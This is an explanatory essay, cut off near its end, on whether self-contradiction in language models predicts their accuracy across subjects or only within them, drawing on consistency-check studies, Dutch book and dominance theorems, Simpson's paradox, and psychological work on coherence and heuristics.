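# Does logical coherence in an AI system track competence across domains or only within them?

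## What coherence and competence are, and two ways one can track the other

A set of answers is coherent if it follows the rules of logic and probability, whether or not the answers are true. A language model that gives an event a 60% chance of happening and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance of not happening is incoherent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. We can tell that at least one is wrong without waiting for the event, but we can't tell which from the numbers alone. If the right probability of the event happening is 40%, only the first answer is wrong, but if it is 50%, both are.

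This makes coherence attractive as a test of AI systems when nobody knows the right answers, because the events haven't happened yet or the system is better at the task than any available judge. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed it for such cases in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and tried it on chess positions, forecasts and legal judgments. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, usually passed their tests. In rare cases, though, its estimate of the winning chances moved by as much as 69% when they rotated or mirrored the board, which changes nothing about the game. Even a beginner can tell from this that one of the two estimates must be badly wrong.

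It is less clear whether such a slip predicts errors on questions nobody tested. A model that contradicts itself about elections might also be unreliable on drug interactions, or it might be unreliable only on elections, or its contradictions might predict its errors poorly on every subject. A subject (or domain) is a group of questions, such as election forecasts, that draw on the same knowledge or skill. The dispute is over whether coherence on one subject predicts accuracy on others.

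### Coherence and how to check it

Yes-or-no answers are coherent if they are logically consistent, meaning they can all be true together. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of LLaMa-2 70b, an older open model, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

Stated probabilities are coherent if a single assignment of chances to the possible outcomes reproduces all of them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures coherence using a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, who showed that stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no bettor can use those odds to make a Dutch book, a combination of bets that wins whatever happens. If the 60% and 60% above are treated as prices, a bettor can sell the model one ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and another that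 pays $1 if it does not, collecting $1.20. The bettor then pays $1 on one of the tickets and keeps 20 cents. The amount a bettor could win for certain in this way is the arbitrage profit, which is zero for coherent forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar express it per unit staked, which makes it 0.10 here.

A coherence check is a set of logically linked questions whose answers must satisfy a known rule. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list ten such rules. Five of the most useful are these, with P for the stated probability:

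| Check | Rule | Answers that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% for rain tomorrow, 60% for no rain |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A′), where A′ is A in other words | 30% that unemployment will rise, 45% that the jobless rate will go up |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | 50% that a team wins the World Cup, 40% that it survives the group stage |
| Conjunction | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | 70% for each of two bills to pass, 30% for both |
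| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% that a candidate is nominated, 80% that she wins if nominated, 20% that both happen |

The checks differ in how hard they are to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies the first four rules but fails the fifth, because half of a half is a quarter, not a half. Paleka and colleagues expect that it would be hard for a forecaster to pass many kinds of check at once without a consistent picture of the world behind its answers, which is a reason to use more than just the negation rule.

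Failures of coherence are common. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, asked small open models for the probability of a claim, then restated the claim as its opposite and flipped every probability shown alongside it. Over 2,304 such cases, Qwen3-4B's paired answers added up to 1.18 on average instead of 1. Imel and Qi point out that the model receives the two requests in separate contexts, so the axioms of probability do not by themselves require the answers to add up to 1. The requirement applies if the number is read as the model's view of the claim rather than its reaction to the sentence.

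How bad a violation is depends on how it is measured. Suppose a model assigns 50% and 60% to an event and its opposite, and 89% and 1% to another such pair. Both totals are ten points away from 100%, and Andrews and Sarkar's measure scores the pairs the same. Paleka and colleagues' measure has an imaginary bettor trade in an automated market where errors near 0% and 100% count more. It gives the first pair about 0.010, which is their threshold for a failed check, and the second about 0.057.

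This literature also uses "consistency" for measures that differ from coherence in the sense above. Self-consistency is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) reports a "family consistency" that counts a group of five logically related questions as consistent only if all five answers are correct. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right but only 60.3% of the families. Family consistency requires an answer key, and a model that was wrong in a perfectly coherent way would score zero, so it mixes coherence with competence, which this report needs to keep separate.

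### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Competence is a loose word. The usual way to measure it is accuracy, the agreement of answers with the facts. For yes-or-no answers that is the share of correct ones. For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

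Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A constant forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is the natural baseline for a forecaster with no information.

Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster that gives rain a 30% chance every day is calibrated, and if it gives "no rain" 70%, it is also coherent. But it doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones, and its Brier score is 0.21. A second forecaster that gives rain a 90% chance on every day it rains and 10% on every dry day has a better Brier score of 0.01. It is far more useful, although it is slightly miscalibrated because its probabilities are too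 close to 50%. A forecaster can therefore do well on any one of coherence, calibration and accuracy without doing well on the others, though one that was perfectly accurate about everything would also be coherent and calibrated.

### What a contradiction proves, and what agreement does not

Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, because reality does not contradict itself, but coherent beliefs can still be false. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, uses an example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which a person who gives heads a probability of 90% and tails 10% is coherent but wrong about any fair coin. Dunwoody connects this with an old dispute in philosophy. On the correspondence theory, a belief is true if it fits the facts, while on the coherence theory it is true if it fits the other beliefs. The standard objection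 to the coherence theory is that a well-made fantasy fits together too. Andrews and Sarkar give a blunter example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is coherent in the sense that no bettor can make a guaranteed profit from them, whatever events the bettor asks about.

With yes-or-no questions the asymmetry fits into one line of arithmetic. Ask a model a large number of questions, each together with its negation. Let *c* be the share of pairs in which the two answers contradict each other, and *w* the share in which they agree and are both wrong. A contradictory pair holds exactly one wrong answer out of two. A coherent pair holds either none or two. So

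error rate = *c*/2 + *w*

An examiner without the answer key can measure *c* but not *w*. If 10% of pairs are contradictory, the error rate is at least 5% and could be as high as 95%. Coherence is informative about accuracy beyond that floor only if *w*, the coherent errors, tends to rise and fall with *c*. Whether it does depends on how a particular kind of system makes its mistakes, not on logic. A model that guesses will contradict itself throughout, while a model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it however the question is phrased.

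Coherent errors are not rare. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 repeated answers per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sorted the errors of nine open models of different sizes into those that varied between samples and those that were the same in every sample. The varying errors were much rarer in larger models, while the repeated ones were about as frequent or slightly more so. Both studies looked at repeated answers to a single question, which is a weaker test than a logical check, so they do not measure *w* directly. But they give reason to doubt that *w* shrinks whenever *c* does.

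Agreement can still be evidence of competence. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, placed an irrelevant sentence on the same topic in front of each question and measured how far the answers shifted. Across 16 models and six benchmarks, the answers that shifted less were more often right. Coherence doesn't prove competence, so the case for using it as a guide has to rest on tendencies like this one. The direction of the tendency can also vary. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a U-shaped pattern across models, in which some of the weakest were highly consistent under paraphrase because they gave the same wrong answers each time.

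### Which model to trust, and where to trust it

If coherence tracks competence, it could do so in two ways. A between-model comparison tests whether more coherent models are also more accurate, which would help somebody choose a model. A within-model comparison tests whether a single model errs most on the subjects where it contradicts itself most, which would help somebody who already has a model decide when to double-check it.

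The first does not imply the second, as the following invented figures for three models on three subjects show. Each cell gives the contradiction rate and then the error rate, in per cent.

| | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10, 14 | 12, 12 | 14, 10 |
| Model B | 20, 24 | 22, 22 | 24, 20 |
| Model C | 30, 34 | 32, 32 | 34, 30 |

Across the three models, the contradiction rates on subject 1 are 10, 20 and 30, and the error rates on subject 2 are 12, 22 and 32. The correlation between them is exactly +1, as it is for any other pairing of a contradiction column with an error column. Checking the models for contradictions on one subject would therefore be enough to rank them by accuracy on all three. Within each model, however, the correlation across subjects is −1. Model A contradicts itself least on subject 1, where it makes the most errors, and most on subject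 3, where it makes the fewest, so a user who relied on it where it was most coherent would be using it on its worst subject.

The figures are arithmetically possible. If the contradictions come from negation pairs, the formula above gives model A coherent errors of 9%, 6% and 3% on the three subjects, so subject 1 might be one where the model has learned many falsehoods thoroughly. Pooling the data would be misleading. The correlation over all nine cells is about +0.92 because the differences between the models are much larger than the differences within them, and it would look like strong support for both uses.

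Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it has long been a problem in psychology. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* uses typing as an example. Good typists are faster and more accurate than poor ones, so across people higher speed goes with fewer errors, but any given typist makes more errors when typing faster. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, collect further cases and argue that the paradox is most likely to mislead researchers when they apply a finding from one level to another, for instance from differences between people to changes within a person.

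The trap also exists in the evaluation of language models, although the clearest cases do not concern coherence. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, asked whether a skill learned in one African language carries over better to another when a model represents the two languages in similar ways. For the task of recognising names in text, the correlation was −0.18 when all three models were pooled, but between 0.37 and 0.60 within each model. A correlation can also disappear rather than reverse. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.97 across languages between a model's confidence and how far its answers depend on the reasoning it writes out, but a correlation of −0.01 across individual questions within a language.

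A within-model comparison therefore needs its own calculation. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe a standard one, which fits a line to each individual's data, with the same slope for everyone but a separate intercept. This is equivalent to subtracting each individual's average and correlating what remains. In one of their constructed examples, this method gives a correlation of 0.96, while correlating the averages of the same ten people gives 0.13. With models in place of people and subject areas in place of repeated sessions, the method would show where to trust a model, to the extent that a single slope shared by all models can.

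Some differences between subjects affect every model. In the table, A, B and C all produce the most contradictions and the fewest errors on subject 3. One possible explanation is that its checks contain more linked questions. Andrews and Sarkar note that their arbitrage profit can only stay level or rise as more events enter the set, so a model will tend to look less coherent on a subject whose checks have more linked questions, even if it knows the subject well. Subtracting both the model's average and the subject's average from the invented figures leaves nothing to correlate, so the reversal comes entirely from differences between subjects. Real contradiction rates are comparable across subjects only if the checks are similar in number and difficulty, or if the examiner compares a model's rate on a subject with other models' rates on the same subject.

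### A grid that would separate the views

The ideal test of how far coherence tracks competence across subjects would measure the coherence and accuracy of a few dozen models on several subjects. For each pair of subjects *i* and *j*, it would then compute the correlation across models between coherence on *i* and accuracy on *j*. These correlations form a grid, with same-subject pairs on the diagonal. Roughly equal values on and off the diagonal would suggest a general signal, so that a model's coherence on election forecasts would be as informative about its accuracy on drug interactions as about its accuracy on elections. High values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere would suggest a local signal. The result could also fall in between, for example if the signal carries over to related subjects but weakens as subjects become less similar.

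All nine cells of the invented table's grid are +1, the most general signal possible, yet within every model the contradictions still point to the wrong subject. The grid can help a reader decide which model to trust, but deciding on which subjects to trust it also requires the within-model calculation.

The accuracy figures in a grid should come from questions outside the coherence checks. A contradiction is itself an error, so using the same questions for both would let the term *c*/2 inflate the diagonal by arithmetic alone. A uniformly high grid could also arise because stronger models are better at everything, including staying consistent, a possibility that Paleka and colleagues raise about the link they found among forecasting models. To tell whether coherence adds anything beyond general ability, one would have to compare models of similar ability, or check whether coherence still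 predicts accuracy after controlling for an ordinary benchmark score.

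## The case that coherence is a sign of general competence

The best mathematical reason to expect coherent forecasters to be accurate is a theorem that for every incoherent (self-contradictory) set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better however things turn out. Finding that coherent set takes no knowledge of the facts. Bruno de Finetti proved the first version, for squared errors, and it closely resembles his theorem about betting.

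### From sure losses to sure errors

The Dutch book theorem covers any incoherent odds, not only those on an event and its opposite. A forecaster that gives a 95% chance of snow tomorrow and a 55% chance of rain or snow is incoherent, because rain or snow must be at least as likely as snow. A bettor can sell the forecaster a 95-cent ticket that pays $1 if it snows, and buy from it a 55-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains or snows. The bettor is now 40 cents ahead and will keep at least that much whatever the weather. If it snows, the two payouts cancel. If it only rains, the bettor collects another dollar, and if it stays dry, neither ticket pays.

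*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out an easy way to show, using averages, that coherent odds never allow a Dutch book. At coherent odds, every ticket costs its average payout across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Any combination of tickets therefore has an average profit of zero, so none can make a profit in every outcome, because its average would then be positive.

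As an argument about accuracy, this has an obvious gap. A forecaster can refuse to bet, and losing money to a clever bettor is not the same as being wrong about the weather. The dominance theorem closes the gap by counting errors instead of money. Suppose a forecaster gives rain 60% and no rain 60%. If it rains, the errors are 0.4 and 0.6, and their squares add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it doesn't rain, the two errors swap places and the total is again 0.52. Lowering both probabilities to 50% gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. (The Brier score is the mean of the squares, so it falls from 0.26 to 0.25.)

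The same repair works for any such pair. Call the stated probabilities *x* for rain and *y* for no rain, and let *s* = *x* + *y* − 1 be the amount by which they miss 100%. The repair subtracts *s*/2 from each. If it rains, the total squared error changes from (1 − *x*)² + *y*² to (1 − *x* + *s*/2)² + (*y* − *s*/2)². Multiplying out, the change is −*s*² + *s*²/2, and the calculation for a dry day comes to the same. So

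guaranteed gain = (*x* + *y* − 1)² / 2

Because the gain depends on the square of the contradiction's size, small contradictions reduce accuracy very little. For a pair of probabilities that adds up to 1.18, the average Imel and Qi found for Qwen3-4B, the gain is about 0.016, which would improve the Brier score by only 0.008.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the theorem for any finite list of events and a broad class of scores. For squared error, the proof is geometric. Each possible outcome is a point whose coordinates are 1 for the events that happen and 0 for those that don't. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these points, and together they form a solid shape with the outcomes at its corners. An incoherent forecast lies outside the shape, and the nearest point of the shape is closer to every corner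 than the forecast is. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual outcome's corner, so moving the forecast to that nearest point reduces the error whatever the outcome.

The snow forecast is a numerical example of this. The first two columns use an example from Predd and colleagues, and the third gives the nearest coherent forecast. Each pair lists the probability of snow, followed by the probability of rain or snow.

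| Outcome | Incoherent (0.95, 0.55) | Coherent (0.6, 0.9) | Nearest coherent (0.75, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.205 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| Rain only | 1.105 | 0.37 | 0.625 |
| Dry | 1.205 | 1.17 | 1.125 |

Both coherent forecasts beat the incoherent one in every row. Neither beats the other in every row, because (0.6, 0.9) does better when it only rains. The theorem also establishes that no forecast, coherent or not, dominates a coherent one.

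The result depends on how one scores errors. If the errors are not squared, (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) both have a total error of 1 and the gain disappears. *Accuracy and Coherence* (Joyce, 2009) gives a more striking example, with a fair die and six statements, one for each face, that the face will not come up. A sensible forecaster gives each statement a probability of 5/6. Exactly one statement will be false, so the unsquared errors add up to 10/6, or about 1.67. A forecaster that is certain of all six is incoherent, because they can't all be true, but its total error is only 1. On every throw, the incoherent forecaster has a lower total error than the sensible one if errors are unsquared, but a higher one if they are squared (1 compared with 0.83).

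The usual reason for preferring squared errors is that they reward honesty. Predd and colleagues calculate that someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a squared error of 0.24 from saying 60% and 0.2425 from saying 65%. With unsquared errors the figures are 0.48 and 0.47, so exaggerating lowers the expected error. Statisticians call a score proper if stating one's real belief gives the best expected result, and the theorem holds for every continuous proper score that adds up errors event by event. Later work removed the adding-up requirement, and Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, showed that the theorem does not need full continuity either. Joyce, who in 1998 used a result of this kind to argue that rational beliefs must be coherent, concedes in the later paper that he poorly justified some of his original assumptions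 about accuracy, but using a proper score for forecasting seems to me well motivated.

### Why the theorem does not rank forecasters

The main objection to using the theorem as evidence of competence is that it compares a forecast with a corrected version of itself, not with whatever another coherent forecaster says. If the true chance of rain is 60%, a coherent forecaster that gives rain 10% and no rain 90% has an expected total error of 0.6 × 1.62 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.98, while an incoherent forecaster that gives each 60% has an expected total error of 0.52. The only coherent forecasts guaranteed to beat the incoherent one give rain between about 49% and 51%.

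It helps to split the expected error into parts. If *p* is the real chance of rain and *m* is the probability of rain after the repair, then

expected error = 2*p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* + *y* − 1)²/2 + 2(*m* − *p*)²

The first term is the error due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid, the second is the error due to incoherence, and the third is the error that remains once the forecasts are made coherent. For the forecaster who gave 60% and 60%, the terms are 0.48, 0.02 and 0.02. For the one who gave 10% and 90%, they are 0.48, 0 and 0.50. An examiner who doesn't know *p* can measure the second term but not the third, just as an examiner without an answer key can count contradictions between yes-or-no answers but not wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

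So the theorem implies that a more coherent forecaster loses less accuracy to incoherence, but it might still be much less accurate overall. The same applies to one forecaster on two subjects. If its election forecasts are incoherent and its forecasts about drug interactions are coherent, somebody could improve the election forecasts without learning anything about politics, but either set might be closer to the truth. The incoherence of the election forecasts also doesn't imply anything about the drug forecasts, because when two sets of events have no logical connection, the best repair treats each set separately and the total guaranteed gain is the sum of the separate gains.

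The theorem still gives the general view some support. It establishes that incoherence makes a forecast less accurate by at least a measurable amount. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that this holds even when only some of the rules of probability are checked, because moving a forecast to the nearest one that satisfies those rules also reduces the squared error in every possible outcome. A prediction about untested questions also requires a reason to think that forecasters with a large second term tend to have a large third term. The other two arguments are attempts to supply that reason.

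### The world-model argument

Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster needs a consistent picture of the world to pass many kinds of check at once. If so, that picture would presumably also inform its answers to questions nobody has checked.

The mathematics supports part of this, since a coherent forecast is a weighted mix of possible worlds. In the snow example, the possible worlds are snow, rain only and dry, and the forecast (0.6, 0.9) gives them weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The forecast (0.95, 0.55) would require a weight of −40% on "rain only", which is impossible. A fully coherent forecaster therefore answers as if it had a list of scenarios with a fixed weight for each, whether or not it contains anything like that list.

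Small checks don't establish this much. A model could give each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning an election that only one of them can win, and give any two of them a 0% chance of both winning. Every pair passes the conjunction check, since 50% + 50% − 100% is 0%. But the three chances add up to 150%, and the total can't exceed 100% when only one candidate can win. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as events are added, and ten yes-or-no events allow up to 1,024. Dragonevskiy notes that verifying full coherence is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large set of questions. On this view, any practical forecaster is coherent only up to some level of complexity. More complex checks are therefore more informative, because a forecaster is less likely to pass them by applying a rule to one pair of sentences at a time.

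However, a forecaster can pass checks at any level of complexity by assigning 100% probability to a single scenario, like the one who was certain that every stock would rise by 150%. Dragonevskiy found signs of something similar in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When the questions all had the same format, its typical violation was close to zero, but most of its answers were also close to 0% or 100%. The world-model argument is much more persuasive for a forecaster that gives many different intermediate probabilities and still keeps them consistent. Even then, it shows only that the forecaster has a joint picture, which may be wrong.

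### Are coherent claims more likely to be true?

Philosophers have long debated whether the coherence of a set of claims is evidence that they are true. By coherence they usually mean that the claims support each other, which is stronger than not contradicting each other. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) gives the example of three studies that report melting glaciers, rising sea levels and a warming sea surface.

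The classic argument comes from C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 considered unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names a suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty is 30%. If two witnesses name the same suspect, it rises to 62%, and with three it is 86%. Agreement raises the probability because there are many possible false stories, so witnesses who are wrong rarely tell the same one by accident.

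In 1985 Laurence BonJour went further and argued that agreement between independent witnesses could make a story credible even if no single report had any credibility on its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson refuted this under the standard definition of independence. In the entry's example, a witness with no credibility names the culprit 10% of the time, the same as a random guess. However many such witnesses agree, the probability that they are right stays at 10%. Roche replies in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that this doesn't refute the view that beliefs get their justification from coherence, because its defenders can accept that single beliefs have some credibility.

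A second set of results is more damaging. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is likelier to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses sets of three claims whose order depends on how reliable the witnesses are. These invented figures show how that can happen:

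| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true, before any reports | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 20% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 90% |
| All three false | 70% | 0% |
| All true, if witnesses are 10 times likelier to report a true claim than a false one | 83% | 92% |
| All true, if they are only twice as likely to | 35% | 31% |

Set 2 is more credible than set 1 if the witnesses are good, but less credible if they are poor. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, so it ranks the two sets the same way in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

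This rules out a guarantee but not a tendency, which is enough for a practical test. Hartmann and Trpin looked for such a tendency using computer simulations. They generated random sets of two to seven claims, chose one possible world as the real one, and tested whether they could use coherence to distinguish the sets that were entirely true from the others. All four measures of coherence did modestly better than chance, with averages roughly between 0.55 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect discrimination. Because a well-made fantasy is coherent too, they also required that a true piece of evidence support each claim.

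These results should be applied to AI models with care, because two answers from the same model are not independent. If both draw on the same mistaken source, they will agree on the mistake. Lewis's argument therefore works best for errors that differ from one answer to the next.

### The shared-process argument

Coherence might also be evidence about the source rather than about the claims. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed in 2007 that, in a standard case with witnesses, the witnesses are more likely to be reliable when their reports are more coherent by some measures. Schubert later proved that this doesn't hold in general for any measure of coherence, but the idea is important for the view that coherence is a sign of general competence, because a reliable witness is worth listening to on other matters.

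A language model uses the same network to answer questions about elections and about drug interactions. To answer coherently, it has to recognise when two differently worded questions concern the same event, handle "not" and "unless" correctly, and follow a claim to its consequences. It needs the same skills to get the right answer on almost any subject. A model that handles negation badly when forecasting elections would probably also handle it badly when reading a warning about which drugs not to combine. Some psychologists similarly attribute human incoherence to noise in judgments that people base on a small sample of remembered or imagined cases.

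In a simple model, each answer is the right probability plus a random slip, and the slips are independent and average zero, with standard deviation *σ*. For a negation pair, the error due to incoherence, (*x* + *y* − 1)²/2, then averages *σ*². The error that remains after the repair, 2(*m* − *p*)², also averages *σ*². On average, half of the avoidable error would therefore show up as incoherence, and an examiner could estimate the total by doubling that half. If *σ* were the same on every subject, the examiner could also use answers on one subject to estimate the error on another. Suppose the probabilities in each election pair typically add up to 14 percentage points more or less than 100%. This implies slips of about 10 points per answer, so the examiner could estimate an avoidable error of about 0.02 for each pair of questions on drug interactions without asking any of them.

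But a model can also be systematically wrong. If it overestimates the chance of a dangerous interaction by *d* and underestimates the chance of no interaction by the same amount, the two answers still add up to 100%. This adds 2*d*² to the hidden error and nothing to the visible part. A bias of 20 points adds 0.08, which is four times the error from the slips, and no negation check on either subject would reveal it.

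The shared-process argument therefore needs two assumptions. Slips must be about equally common across subjects, or at least rise and fall together, and systematic errors must either be small or be more common in models that slip more. The first assumption is plausible to the extent that slips come from reading and reasoning rather than from gaps in knowledge. The second is also somewhat plausible, because a false belief usually has consequences that clash with true beliefs, so a model that is good at following consequences has more chances to notice the error. But it can notice a clash only if it holds the relevant true belief, so how often it does depends on how much it already knows about the subject.

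## The case that coherence is local, or only a by-product of ability

The shared-process argument depends on the assumption that a system answers questions on different subjects in much the same way. Defenders of the local view reject this assumption. They think judgment is a collection of methods that suit particular settings, so coherence in one setting is little evidence of anything in another. Defenders of the by-product view accept that coherence and accuracy go together across subjects, but they think this is only because more capable systems have more of both. If they are right, we can learn nothing from a system's coherence that we couldn't learn from an ordinary test of ability.

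### Ecological rationality

The local view owes most to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whose research centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use when they can't calculate the best answer. The centre calls a person's collection of heuristics the adaptive toolbox. A heuristic is ecologically rational to the degree that it suits the environment where people use it, whether or not its results obey the rules of logic.

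Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, apply this standard to coherence. Their example of a coherent but false belief is the South African government's doubt that HIV causes AIDS. Researchers estimate that about 330,000 people died because this doubt delayed treatment.

The argument that coherence is local depends more on where coherence comes from. Arkes and colleagues describe a study in which male fish watched their rivals fight in pairs and worked out the ranking from the results. If A beats B and B beats C, a fish can infer by transitivity that A would beat C, and so avoid fights it would lose. Arkes and colleagues call this ability a domain-specific adaptation. If that is right, a fish that is coherent about its rivals might not be coherent about food.

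People also seem to become coherent where incoherence costs them money. A person might choose one bet over another but ask a higher price for the one they turned down, which allows a trader to exploit them. Arkes and colleagues searched 1,036 articles on such reversals and found only four that tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of trading in which reversals cost people money. People's coherence about bets might therefore reflect experience with bets more than a general habit of mind.

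Limited time also makes full coherence impossible. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each. These 3,000 beliefs form about 4.5 million pairs. At one second per pair, comparing them all would take about 156 eight-hour days, though the paper says more than six years, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A person who compares only the beliefs that come to mind together would be coherent in some areas but not across all of them.

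Arkes and colleagues knew of only one study that compared people's coherence with their accuracy. *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) surveyed economists about cancer screening and found no link between the two. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful isn't evidence that it is harmless.

### Thorstad's trade-off

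David Thorstad (2024), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, makes a stronger claim. He argues that thinkers with limited resources often have to give up some coherence to become more accurate. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A limited thinker can't consider everything relevant to every question, so it needs methods that use only part of the information.
2. No simple method works well everywhere. Up to a point, the thinker becomes more accurate by using a greater variety of methods, and by using more information or effort on some questions than on others.
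3. Two related questions may then receive different treatment, and nothing guarantees that the answers will fit together.
4. Past some point, therefore, changes that make the thinker more accurate also tend to make it less coherent, and restoring coherence means going back to less accurate methods.

In one of his examples, a person guesses which of two cities is larger. The person has five clues, such as whether a city has an airport, and starts with the most reliable. A higher number in the table is evidence of a larger city.

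| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A heuristic called "take the best" judges which of two cities is larger by the first clue on which they differ. It ranks C above B and B above A, which is coherent, but the city that does better on the best clue always wins, however badly it does on the rest. A more careful rule keeps checking clues until one city is ahead by two. It judges A larger than B after all five clues, and B larger than C after four. But it judges C larger than A after only two, so its three judgments can't all be true.

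Thorstad reasons that as the required lead grows, the careful rule approaches a simple count of all the clues, which often does about as well as more elaborate statistical methods. He doesn't measure how much accuracy the rule gains. In his example, a full count favors A over B by three clues to one, B over C by four to one, and A over C by three to two, so the ranking is coherent again. The contradiction therefore comes from stopping early, and a thinker that could use all five clues would avoid it here, although counting can produce cycles in other examples. Thorstad accepts that using all the information would sometimes solve the problem, but points out that limited thinkers often can't do so.

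The trade-off can also come from using several methods. Suppose someone buys cereal for their aunt every week. They think carefully about which brand she would like, rely on that judgment from memory for months, and then think again. If the usual brand has gradually become smaller and more expensive, they may reverse their judgment even though nothing has changed since the previous week. A shopper who used one crude rule every week might never reverse their judgment, but might keep buying the wrong cereal.

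This seems to conflict with the dominance theorem, which guarantees that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate. Thorstad accepts the theorem but replies that it compares sets of beliefs, not the methods that produce them. Changing a thinker's method to make it coherent might also make its beliefs worse in other ways. This reply is less persuasive for an AI system, because a separate program can make a small set of its probabilities coherent after it has answered, without changing how it arrives at them.

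As further evidence, Thorstad notes that researchers find fewer violations of logic and probability in other animals than in humans, and no credible ones in plants. He suggests that complex thinking brings both better judgments and more ways to be incoherent. But researchers can also test humans for many more kinds of incoherence, for example by asking them for the probability of a conjunction.

Thorstad doesn't discuss whether coherence carries over between subjects, but his argument implies that it can be a poor guide to where a system is competent. A system that used one crude rule for elections and several careful methods for medicine could be more coherent about elections but more accurate about medicine. Someone who judged it by its contradictions would then wrongly conclude that it was less reliable about medicine.

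But the known trade-offs may be small. Thorstad claims only that they occur often, and he constructed his examples. Arkes and colleagues cite an analysis that checked 51 environments for three conditions, each of which makes a rule like "take the best" give exactly the same answer as a rule that weighs every clue. At least one condition held in 90% to 97% of comparisons. If simple and elaborate rules agree that often, the choice between them can't affect accuracy much in those environments.

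### Fragments and joined-up pictures

For language models, the local view rests instead on the fact that their knowledge comes from training text, which covers some subjects much more densely than others. The text may include thousands of documents that connect a famous person's career, marriage and family, but only a sentence about somebody obscure. A model could therefore have a connected account of the famous person's life and only fragments of the obscure person's.

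He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, asked the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo whether one person was married to another, and then asked again with the names swapped. OLMo's training data is public, so they could count how often each name appears in it. For 1,005 marriages between somebody with at least 100,000 mentions and somebody with at most about 1,000, the model recognised 71% with the famous name first, but only 45% with the obscure name first. It therefore contradicted itself on at least 26% of these couples. The gap narrowed to 18 points when the less famous spouse had between 1,000 and 10,000 mentions, and to 9 points between 10,000 and 100,000, and disappeared when both spouses were famous.

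This is the most direct evidence that training data affects where a model contradicts itself, but it has two weaknesses. For couples in which both partners are famous, the comparison uses overall recognition rates, so contradictions in opposite directions would cancel out. All the marriages were real, so a model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly.

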